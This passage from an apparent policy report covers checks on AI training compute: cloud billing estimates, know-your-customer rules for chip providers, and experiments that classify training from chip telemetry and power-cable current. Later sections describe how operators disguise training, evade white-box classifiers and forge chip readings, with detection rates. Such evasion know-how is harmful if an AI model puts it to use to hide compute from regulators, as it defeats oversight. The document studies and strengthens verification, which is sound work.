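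16,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, the figure is about 3.3 × 10^25. Both figures are above the EU threshold of 10^25 and below the US threshold of 10^26. But the peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic is twice as high, which would raise the upper limit to 1.6 × 10^26. The provider therefore cannot rule out a run above 10^26 from the bill alone, although even in 8-bit such a run would need 61% utilisation, which is implausibly high.

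A customer aiming for 10^26 operations in 60 days would need about 48,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Heim and Egan put the cost at $350 million or more, assuming $5 per chip-hour. Prices have fallen a long way since. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that one-year H100 rentals dropped to just over $2 an hour during 2024, which would bring the cost down to around $150 million. (*Governing Through the Cloud* gives a larger requirement of 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but those figures multiply out to 1.6 × 10^26.)

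A bill can overstate the computing done, because customers pay for reserved chips even when they are idle. AI chips have counters that log the instructions they execute, so a provider with server records can measure utilisation instead of assuming it. If the counters showed an average of 30% of peak over the 60 days, the estimate would be 2.5 × 10^25. This is still only an upper limit for any one training run.

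The chip type and hours used are much more useful to a regulator than the amount a customer spent, because spending can give an unreliable chip count. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion into chips, using typical rental prices, and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. An estimate from OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity was very close, at 1.74 million. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gave 506,000 and the power method 384,000. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's electrical capacity at about 75% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have paid less per chip, or added most of its capacity late in the year.

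### What the customer was doing with the chips

A bill for 16,000 H100s does not show what the customer did with them. A large bill is also weak evidence of frontier work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* argues that most AI computing capacity probably goes to users other than frontier labs.

Other records can narrow the possibilities. In an appendix, Heim and Egan list signs that a provider could look for without reading any code:

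- **The network the customer ordered.** Ordinary large-scale training needs thousands of chips on one fast network. A company serving users can run many separate copies of its model, each on a small group of chips, and spread them over several data centres.
- **Traffic to the outside.** A cluster that serves users sends a constant stream of short replies to many different internet addresses.
- **The daily pattern.** Demand from users usually falls at night. Training also stops at times, but the cause is normally a fault, so the gaps are irregular.
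- **Similarity between chips.** Training keeps its chips synchronised, so their power use and network traffic rise and fall together.

The first sign of a large training run appears before any computing starts, because the customer has to request the network. In 2023, a request for more than 512 AI chips usually led to negotiations with the provider, which often designed large clusters for a particular customer. The provider's sales team is therefore likely to know about a large training cluster months in advance.

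Heim and Egan call their list early research, and they did not test it on real customers. Some of the signs have probably become less reliable as training has changed. When a model generates answers for reinforcement learning, or synthetic data for a later model, it sends little data to the outside and its workload need not fall at night. A provider looking at traffic would probably classify this work as training. That would be correct for reinforcement learning, but the provider might make the same judgement wrongly about a company that runs a finished model around the clock to analyse its own documents. Reinforcement learning can also be mistaken for ordinary use of a finished model if the model practises tasks that involve searching the web, because the searches create outside traffic.

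AWS and other providers already do something similar to detect cryptocurrency mining, which their terms restrict. Heim and Egan cite this as a proof of principle, although mining software is probably much easier to recognise than a new training method. A provider could also train a classifier on its cluster and server records, or ask customers to declare their work and then look for inconsistencies.

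### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have to establish who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips. The duties would apply only to customers whose total use reached a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, and in their later comment they supported 10^26 operations.

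The provider would count each customer's chip-hours and convert them into operations. It would get a warning when a customer reached, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If it had not finished its checks by 100%, it would have to cut off access. The checks would cover the company's registration, its directors and anyone who owned at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. The customer would describe what it wanted the chips for, and the provider would watch for use that did not fit the description. The provider would also report customers that matched a government list of high-risk features, such as an unclear source of funding.

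The utilisation that the provider assumes makes a large difference to when the warnings arrive. The following table applies the scheme to a customer with 16,000 H100s, a threshold of 10^26 operations and 16-bit arithmetic:

| Share of threshold | Chip-hours at 40% utilisation | Days to reach it | Chip-hours at peak | Days to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 million | 91 | 14 million | 37 |
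| 80% | 56 million | 146 | 22 million | 59 |
| 100% | 70 million | 183 | 28 million | 73 |

By the end of the 60-day rental, a provider that assumed peak performance would have received both warnings, while one that assumed 40% of peak would have received neither. The more cautious assumption of peak performance seems better here, because a false warning leads only to an identity check on a customer spending tens of millions of dollars.

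False warnings would be common in any case. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use, including experiments, may be two to four times the compute in the final training run, so a customer whose total has just reached 10^26 may have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25. The count also needs a time limit, since a customer with only 2,000 H100s would reach 70 million chip-hours after four years.

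Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases because frontier models cost so much more than others that most customers would either stay far below the threshold or exceed it from the start. This was reasonable in 2023, but as prices fall and companies rent more chips to serve users, the scheme will flag more firms that are not training large models. It would still give a government a list of every firm that could be training one, which is useful when the alternative is to wait for developers to report themselves.

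The history of banking suggests that the reporting duty would need enforcement. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers also learned to split large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, and a developer could similarly split its computing between providers.

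*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement in which providers calculate each customer's total operations and report them twice a year to the US government or an accredited auditor, supported by billing and utilisation records. This would provide good evidence for a later investigation, but a 60-day run that began just after one report would end about four months before the next was due.

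### What providers do at present

No provider appears to have published a 2025 or 2026 pilot that used its records to identify or report large training runs. The technical basis exists, since Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research on how they collect and analyse data about the jobs in their clusters, and Google and Alibaba have released some of the data. But they did this to run their clusters better. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a law journal article, found that the leading providers monitor resource use for performance, planning and security. It found no public sign that they examine the models their customers train.

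*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a letter from a CNAS fellow in Issues in Science and Technology (spring 2026), describes what providers know about their customers as "informal awareness". Providers probably know a fair amount about their largest customers, but US law did not then require them to verify that information or pass it on. The letter gives the example of Shenzhen University, which used restricted Nvidia chips through AWS. AWS must have had billing records for the account, but the public learned about the chip use from Reuters journalists who had searched Chinese procurement documents.

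### How much frontier training uses rented chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading US developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.19 million, nearly all of it rented. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used another 3.19 million, mostly from their parent companies. Rented chips therefore made up about 48% of the total. The estimates for individual companies are uncertain, and the rented share falls to 30% if the two renters are at the low ends of their 90% intervals and the other three are at the high ends. It rises to 64% in the reverse case.

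These figures combine training, research and serving users, and nobody outside the companies knows the split for all five. If the split is roughly similar across the companies, about half of their frontier training runs on rented chips. The estimate leaves out Chinese developers, and it may now be too low because SpaceX has since started renting capacity to Anthropic and Google.

A regulator would need to approach only a few companies for the records. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI found that their combined share grew by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. But those five include Google and Meta, which train frontier models themselves.

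When a developer uses its own company's chips, the records still exist, but the company that keeps them is the one under investigation. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that the incentives to collude on false reports are unusually strong in such cases. The same warning covers providers with close financial ties to a developer, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, so some companies that rent out chips are not fully independent either. The study suggests spot checks, whistleblower schemes and licences for providers. These could work, but they amount to regulating the developer directly, which relying on an independent provider was meant to avoid.

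### Leases, resellers and mixed use

Some developers rent a whole site. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 700,000 of Amazon's own AI chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic was probably the only major user. A bill for a site like this adds little to a satellite estimate except that one customer has all the chips all the time. Amazon, as the operator, should at least have network and power records.

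A company that leases out machines for its customer to run may have much less information about their use. *Anthropic's S-1*, a post by Augment on an investment site, describes a reported debt deal of roughly $36 billion, unconfirmed at the time, for a company set up to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. That company would know how many chips it had leased out but might have no record of how they were used. At OpenAI's Abilene site, a regulator would first have to find out whether the relevant logs are held by Crusoe, which built the site, or Oracle, which owns the chips.

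Resellers cause a similar difficulty, because the provider's bill lists the reseller, not the company using the chips. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate these sub-tenants, but each additional reseller between the provider and the user makes a false identity easier to maintain.

An American scheme would largely not reach foreign providers, and strict rules in one country might drive customers to others. The United States has some influence through its chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop remote access from undermining its limits on chip exports. The rule gives foreign data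 centres a reason to find out who owns their customers, but the licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on whether it trains a model.

Billing and usage records are hardest to interpret for clusters that both train models and serve users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development. Experiments took most of the research share in 2024, and if they still did in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of the total. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's whole fleet could perform 10^26 operations in less than two days, so no one could tell from its combined bill whether a particular run crossed the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that operators account for their compute by keeping a register of the jobs on their chips. A provider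 could compare this register with its own network and power records.

It can even be unclear whose computing it is. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own services, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Epoch AI found that its estimates for the two developers could change by 10–25% depending on whether it counted the chips that run these services.

### Privacy and commercial secrets

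Cloud companies compete partly on customer privacy. AWS promises not to access customers' content without their consent, except where the law requires it, and Microsoft denies its staff access by default. AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer "confidential computing", in which hardware isolates a customer's work so that even the provider cannot read it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that know-your-customer rules for cloud companies conflict with privacy law.

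Customers outside the United States have particular reason to worry about providers reporting them to the US government. In 2022, that government used its foreign surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, and a duty to report European customers to the US government could be struck down too. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers could instead report to the government of the customer's own country, if that country is a US ally.

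The number of chips a developer rents, and when, is also a commercial secret, because competitors could use it to estimate how large the next model will be and roughly when to expect it. Some providers are competitors themselves. If providers shared these details with each other, they might also break US antitrust law, so Heim and Egan suggest that each provider could share them only with the government.

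The usual reply to privacy concerns is that coarse records are enough. A government can learn that a customer rented 48,000 chips for two months without seeing the customer's model, and only a few companies rent on that scale. Issues in Science and Technology compares this to banks' reports on customers, which people do not normally consider surveillance of everyone's finances.

Lu's legal analysis largely supports this reply for the United States. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches does not cover the telephone numbers a person dials, because the caller gives them to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of computing use the same way and to give encrypted content more protection, though courts have not yet ruled on this kind of cloud data. Free-speech law also probably lets the government require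 a company to report facts, such as the amount and timing of computing, but the government faces a harder test if it demands an opinion. The Commerce Department's proposed cloud rule would have required an opinion, because providers would have had to judge whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks.

Coarse records are enough to identify the customers who could have trained a model above a threshold. To find out which of them did, a provider needs the network and server readings, and the privacy objection is stronger for these. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers analyse those readings themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would keep most of the data private, but the government would have to trust the provider's judgement. Providers would still have the coarse records under confidential computing, because they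 must count the chips a customer uses to bill for them, even if they cannot read anything on those chips.

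## Experiments that classify workloads from chip telemetry

A provider might analyse telemetry, the figures that a chip or server reports about itself, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Providers often have little else to go on, because cloud platforms run customers' software inside virtual machines. Chen, Chien and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry* that this leaves operators with little insight into the work. Telemetry contains no code or data, but it reveals a good deal about what a chip is doing. In the largest experiment so far, a classifier recognised 99% of training. False alarms and forged readings are harder problems than missed training.

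### Telling one neural network from another

An early public test came from a computing centre that wanted to use its machines more efficiently. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provided labelled recordings of 3,430 jobs on NVIDIA V100s, chips two generations older than the H100. Each recording lasted about a minute and included seven measurements, among them power, temperature and memory use. The task was to identify from a recording which of 26 neural networks the chip was training.

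A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had the highest accuracy, at 93%. Accuracy depended on which minute of each job the classifier received. With the first minute, no method did better than 83%, probably because loading data looks much the same whatever the network.

These results provide little evidence about detecting a frontier run. All the labelled jobs were training, so the experiment could not show whether telemetry separates training from inference. The networks were also small, and most processed images. The only language models were BERT and a reduced version of it. Nobody was trying to disguise the jobs.

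### A test on 1,404 runs

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether telemetry can show if a chip is training a model or doing something else, which is the distinction that matters for a compute rule. They used nine counters that NVIDIA chips already provide: how busy the processor and the memory are, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the host computer. They read each counter once a second, which does not measurably slow the chip.

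The experiment covered nine types of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop model to the B200, a recent data centre chip. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, and 421 of those were disguised as something else. 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. The runs took about 117 chip-hours and 65 hours of clock time, so the average run lasted less than three minutes.

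Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They then trained a random forest of 400 trees on four-fifths of the runs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every run had been tested. They kept all windows from one run in the same group, so no forest was tested on a run it had been trained on.

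The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Shortening the window to five seconds made almost no difference.

The classifier also worked on types of chip it had not been fitted to. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight of the nine types, it was at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work on the ninth. It needed varied examples, because classifiers fitted to a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data centre chips. Many of the same programs ran on several types of chip, which made the test easier. This may be why accuracy on the RTX 5090, a consumer chip, was higher when the classifier was fitted without any data from that chip (100%) than when it was fitted to other runs on it (97.6%).

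### Which physical features matter

Training needs about three times as much computation per token as reading the same text, because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator cannot avoid this extra computation without giving up the training, and they expect energy to become a more important feature as evaders learn to defeat the other features. But the ratio alone does not identify training, because a monitor does not know how many tokens a chip has processed, and a chip that serves three times as many tokens could use the same energy as one that trains.

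Other measures of how hard a chip is working have the same weakness. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work, mostly inference, on one type of H100 and measured the number of operations per byte moved from memory. In 101 of them (35%), this number fell within the range for training. Prompt processing by language models matched training almost exactly.

The classifier therefore needs to use changes over time. In the version that Rahman and Tajdari recommend for deployment, a first stage uses all the features to separate AI from other computing. A second stage separates training from inference using only the shape and regularity of the readings, not the absolute levels of power and memory. The kinds of feature that helped most with difficult disguises were cumulative energy, how power and memory use vary together, and how quickly memory use settles at a steady level.

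It is less clear how much the classifier relies on the basic training cycle. One reading a second can only resolve cycles longer than two seconds, but Kimpson and colleagues put the typical cycle of a large run at about one second. On such a run, the classifier would probably have to use slower patterns, such as pauses and changes in memory.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, supports the view that timing carries much of the signal. It reports on a verifier that had only recordings of Llama training as examples and measured how closely other workloads resembled them. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the examples, and inference was further away. But training an image model was also far away, and BERT training was near the boundary. A verifier of this kind recognises training that resembles its examples, but might miss a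 new method that produced a different pattern.

### Disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then refitted the classifier to catch them, ending with 20 families of disguise. The refitted classifier caught every disguise among its examples, but a real evader would presumably try something new. To test that case, Rahman and Tajdari left out one family at a time, fitted the classifier to everything else, and measured how much of the missing family it detected.

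| Disguise left out of the examples | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 18 families designed without access to the classifier, mean | 95.2% |
| Hardest of those 18 | 59% |
| Four families that spread training over several chips | 99.6–100% |
| White-box, training a whole model | 87% |
| White-box, LoRA | 43% |
| All 20 families, mean | 92.2% |

"White-box" means that the evader could examine the classifier's internals. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of parameters. The classifier did worst on LoRA, but that result matters less for a compute threshold than the 87% figure, because a developer cannot build a frontier model from scratch with LoRA. The means weight every family equally, so they do not predict the detection rate against an evader who finds the best disguise and uses only that one.

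Even the white-box figures may be too favourable. The evader had studied the fourth-round classifier, but the 43% and 87% come from a later one already trained on other white-box disguises. Against the fourth-round classifier, the best disguise escaped detection 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari treat such access as a disaster comparable to someone stealing the classifier from a regulator. A forum reply, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, objects that states in a treaty would insist on inspecting the detector, so every party would have this access from the start.

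Disguises take up chip time, however. If a disguise leaves each chip only a tenth of its time for training, the run needs ten times as many chip-hours. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would then take about 290,000 H100s instead of 29,000. Rahman and Tajdari call such overhead unviable at frontier scale, but they leave the performance penalty of white-box disguises to future work. A state might also accept overhead that a company would not.

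### False alarms when training is rare

Training made up a much larger share of the test data than it would in many real searches. The published rates imply that a little over half of the windows were training, and 97.4% of the alarms were correct. If the same classifier monitors chips that mostly do other work, a much larger share of its alarms will be false.

If 1% of 10,000 windows are training, the classifier flags 99 of the 100 training windows and 303 (3.06%) of the other 9,900. About a quarter of the 402 alarms are correct. At the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1% for half the alarms to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct.

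A verifier could reduce false alarms by waiting for alarms in three separate windows before acting. If errors in different windows were independent, other work would trigger all three alarms only 0.003% of the time (0.0306 cubed), while training would do so 97% of the time. Almost all the remaining alarms would be correct, and the verifier would have many chances to detect a run that lasts for weeks.

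But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a chip that keeps doing the same work keeps producing similar readings. In the extreme case, 3.06% of non-training jobs always look like training and the others never do, and repetition achieves nothing. An intermediate case is more plausible. Suppose 2% of non-training jobs always trigger an alarm, and the rest do so independently about 1.1% of the time. The overall false-alarm rate for a single window is still 3.06%, but the benefit of repetition is much smaller:

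| Share of work that is training | Correct alarms, one window | Three windows, independent errors | Three windows, recurring errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 10% | 78% | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 1% | 25% | 99.7% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 97% | 5% |

If errors recur and 1% of workloads are training, the share of alarms that are correct could never rise much above a third, however long the verifier watched. Watching more chips would not solve this either. If 10,000 chips run the same inference service and its telemetry resembles that of training, the classifier may make the same mistake on all of them.

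Rahman and Tajdari report only an overall false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many of the errors are random and how many recur. Some probably recur, because the researchers had to add more examples of language model inference on data centre chips in the final round, which suggests that these workloads had been misclassified.

A provider can reduce false alarms by investigating a recurring one once and adding the job to the classifier's examples. It can also raise the classifier's threshold, though it will then miss more training. The most useful step may be to apply the classifier only to customers whose billing records show enough chip-hours for a large run. Training is likely to be much more common among those customers, so a larger share of the alarms will be correct. This would also remove many correct but irrelevant alarms, such as those set off by a small company fine-tuning a model.

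At the largest sites, even a low error rate means that a lot of computing is misclassified. If a 1 GW site of H100s did nothing but inference for 90 days, the classifier would wrongly label about 47 million chip-hours as training. That is nearly as many as the 56 million chip-hours that a training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations would need at 50% utilisation.

### More detailed counters

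NVIDIA chips can also record details of each small program they run, including the number of operations and the amount of data loaded. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to check the size of a model during inference. Its accuracy figures are not directly comparable to Rahman and Tajdari's because the tasks differ.

According to sept-usc's *Wave*, the code published with the paper, the method looks for model dimensions that fit the observed counter readings. If a company claims to serve a model of at least a certain size, the verifier checks whether a smaller model could have produced the same readings. The tests used versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on three types of chip, including the H100. They also covered an operator that splits a model's layers into smaller calculations to make the model look smaller than it is.

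This could help a verifier check declared inference, for example by confirming that chips are serving the model the operator named. However, Wave reads the counters through NVIDIA's debugging software, and Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200–5,300%, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. That makes continuous use impractical, but spot checks might work if the operator could not predict which requests the verifier would choose. Profiling one request in a thousand would add 1.2–5.3% to the total computing time.

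### From eight chips to a frontier cluster

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, all in one machine. A training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days needs about 3,600 times as many H100s. It takes about 70 million chip-hours, while their whole experiment took 117.

Some of this difference should make detection easier. A large run uses thousands of coordinated chips, so a monitor has many related recordings to compare. In the experiment, disguises spread over several chips were among the easiest to detect, which Rahman and Tajdari attribute partly to distinctive traffic between chips. Their nine counters do not measure that traffic directly, so the classifier must have picked up its effects on other readings. A frontier cluster also sends data between machines over a different kind of network, and the experiment did not test whether this changes the pattern.

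The length of the runs is a less obvious problem. Start-up takes up a noticeable share of a three-minute run, and one of the memory features covers the first 30 seconds. An inspector who begins watching in the sixth week of a run may not see any start-up. The classifier might still work well without start-up data, but nobody appears to have tested this on a run lasting weeks.

The experiment's workloads also differed from those of a large AI company. The largest model Rahman and Tajdari trained had 70 billion parameters. Their training runs did not include large reinforcement-learning jobs, in which much of the computation looks like inference. In such a job, a classifier might correctly label individual chips as generating text and still lead a verifier to underestimate the training run. The experiment also did not include inference for many simultaneous users, which probably occupies more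 chips than any other kind of inference at the largest companies. The 3.06% false-alarm rate therefore may not hold for a commercial AI service, where the number and length of requests change constantly.

The experiment also did not cover chips from other makers. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's chips would each need their own recordings, and leading developers use all three. The disguises relied on standard AI software, so an operator that can write its own low-level code might find better ones. The 98.2% figure is good evidence that the method works on ordinary jobs in a single NVIDIA machine. The detection rate on a company's own frontier cluster could be higher or lower, and the false-alarm rate seems more likely than the detection rate to get worse.

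### Readings that an operator could falsify

All of Rahman and Tajdari's results assume the readings are genuine. This is reasonable when a cloud provider monitors a customer who controls only the software inside a virtual machine, because the provider can read the counters itself. It is much less reasonable when the operator owns the chips or leases whole machines. Such an operator could report readings from an inference job while the chips train a model, and even a classifier that makes no errors on genuine readings would label the training run as inference.

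Ansari rates existing counters as the weakest form of on-chip metering against an adversary, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a monitor would need. The chip must deliver its readings by a route that the operator cannot alter. It must sign them with a key built into the hardware, so that the operator cannot replay old readings. The machine must also prove that it is running the approved monitoring software.

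Current chips do not provide all of this. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, state that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode protects customers' data, but researchers have broken such protections at low cost, and NVIDIA does not claim that the mode resists advanced physical attacks.

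Monfared and colleagues therefore ask what a verifier can learn without trusting either the host or the chip. They send the chip a problem and measure how long it takes to return a correct answer. If other work is occupying the parts of the chip that the problem needs, the answer arrives late. They tried three kinds of problem, which involved searching for a number by trial and error, performing a long chain of calculations that must run in order, and multiplying large matrices. All three took longer when a language model was running on the same chip.

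In the fourth test, the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, requests a calculation that uses the data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for something else, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. In the experiment, a language model with 72 billion parameters could not fit in memory alongside the data, and the delay revealed it. This test hardly slowed other work, but it took up most of the chip's memory. The timed problems, by contrast, drew extra power continuously and noticeably slowed legitimate work.

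These tests show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but not that it is training. Monfared and colleagues ran them alongside inference, did not test them on training, and gave no detection or false-alarm rates. The tests could still help check an operator's claim that a chip is idle or running only a small model. They require a reliable count of chips because they can identify the type of chip that responded but not the individual chip, so an operator could use an undeclared H100 to respond in place of the one being tested.

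A power meter at the wall could expose false power readings from a chip, though it could not check the chip's figures for memory use or clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari put a smart plug on a desktop computer and compared its readings with the chip's own power readings during 49 tests. For ordinary work, a rise of one watt in the chip's reported power matched a rise of 0.97 watts at the wall. Some methods of disguising the workload kept the host's main processor busy, so the rest of the computer drew 180–230 watts instead of the usual 68–80. The plug measured this extra power, which did not appear in the chip's counters.

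Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding proposal for a follow-up project, acknowledges that an evader could exploit weaknesses in NVIDIA's software and the operating system to insert false telemetry. The plan is to surround a set of consumer chips with a thermal camera, microphones, and magnetic and current sensors. Like these sensors, the current probe that Gargiulo and Kulp tested does not rely on figures from the operator's software.

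## Experiments that measure current at a single chip

A verifier that does not trust a chip's reports about itself can clamp its own sensor around the cable that powers the chip. The operator can then change the readings only by changing the chip's work or tampering with the sensor. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that verifiers could add such sensors to existing data centres. In two experiments in the second half of 2026, researchers tested this method on a single NVIDIA H200 and detected nearly all the training, including most of the training they had disguised.

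Both experiments used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around a cable without cutting it. A changing current in the cable produces a changing magnetic field, which creates a small voltage in the loop. The coil does not respond to steady current, and the coil model used here registers only fluctuations faster than 34 cycles a second. A training cycle that repeats once a second is too slow to register directly, but the fast fluctuations grow and shrink as the chip moves between phases of the cycle. Because the coil misses both steady current and the current that the chip draws through its slot on the server's circuit board, it is suited to identifying the chip's work but not to measuring its energy use.

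### Recognising training in five seconds

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million samples a second. They recorded each of 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, ten times during inference and ten times during each of three kinds of training. The other 250 traces covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, matrix multiplication and an idle chip.

They calculated 30 features of each trace, most of which describe how the signal's strength is spread across frequencies. A two-stage random forest, similar to the telemetry classifier, then labelled each trace. It was 97% accurate on language models that were not among its examples, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". Lowering the sampling rate to 38,000 samples a second only reduced accuracy to about 95%.

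The parameter update stands out because its signal is weaker than in the rest of the training cycle. During the forward and backward passes, the chip's arithmetic units are busy and the signal is strong and fairly even. The optimizer then reads the parameters, changes each one slightly and writes them back. This step takes little arithmetic and is limited by memory speed, so the signal briefly drops. Inference has no such step, and although an idle chip also gives a weak signal, that signal is mostly high-frequency noise, while the signal during an update is mostly low-frequency.

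The inference traces contained only prompt processing, the kind of inference that most resembles training. That similarity made the test hard, but the traces left out token generation, which a commercial service does constantly.

### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference, using four strategies. They tested one classifier given only ordinary traces as examples, and a hardened one also given examples of the three strategies it was not being tested on. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals and reflect differences between the 17 models.

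| Disguise | Detection rate, ordinary examples only | Detection rate, hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four strategies | 74–100% | 99–100% |
| The fourth | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The fourth, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The added rule checks any trace labelled as inference for the brief drop that an update leaves. The classifier can miss this drop because its features describe the whole five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for the strategy that had escaped detection, so its 98% result does not show how well it would work against a new strategy. When they set the rule's threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for the first classifier and 2.5 for the hardened one.

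The fourth strategy used LoRA, which matters less for a compute threshold than disguises that keep the full flexibility of training. Gargiulo and Kulp leave such disguises to future work.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%, so the same training takes 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would need 40,000 to 94,000 H100s instead of 29,000. The extra chips would be a serious expense for a company, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that even doubling the training time might not deter a state.

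Gargiulo and Kulp think their fast probe makes disguises harder to maintain than telemetry does. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments tested different disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp also quote 98.2% as the telemetry classifier's average on unfamiliar disguises, but Rahman and Tajdari report 92.2%.

### Checking a chip against its declaration

The designers of a classifier that detects training have to anticipate what hidden training will look like. Scher and Thiergart proposed an alternative in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, watch the permitted workloads run and record their physical traces. They need access to the code again only if a later trace doesn't match. To hide training, an operator has to make its trace match that of a particular permitted workload, which is harder than making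 it not look like training.

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that did this with a sensor outside the chip, and tested the approach on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work was token generation, prompt processing and idling, all with a small language model (168 million parameters). The check uses an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recorded examples at random. A new five-second window that differs from the examples separates from them after few splits and gets a high anomaly score.

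The threshold is the score that 5% of windows in a second set of declared recordings exceed. The monitor scores a new window every second, and an alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, although it had been given no examples of training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows of token generation and 0.1% of idle ones. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 scored episodes of training, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor detected all of them. The median delay was three seconds for the 141 episodes that began when no alarm was on; the other 47 began during an alarm. The experiment did not include shorter episodes, which might also be detectable.

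The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. It raised no alarms during those 28 minutes of token generation, which is statistically compatible with a rate of up to six an hour. The test day included no declared prompt processing. The margin was also thin, since the threshold was 0.629 and the hidden training that most resembled declared work scored as low as 0.658.

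An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. So did training that discarded every update, at least when each window was judged separately. An alarm therefore cannot show that anyone trained a usable model. Kimpson compares it to an "anomaly" in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

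### Templates and attributes

Nuclear inspectors face a similar choice when they must confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. Yan and Glaser describe two approaches in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. An attribute test checks for agreed properties, such as more than 2 kg of plutonium. A template test compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead.

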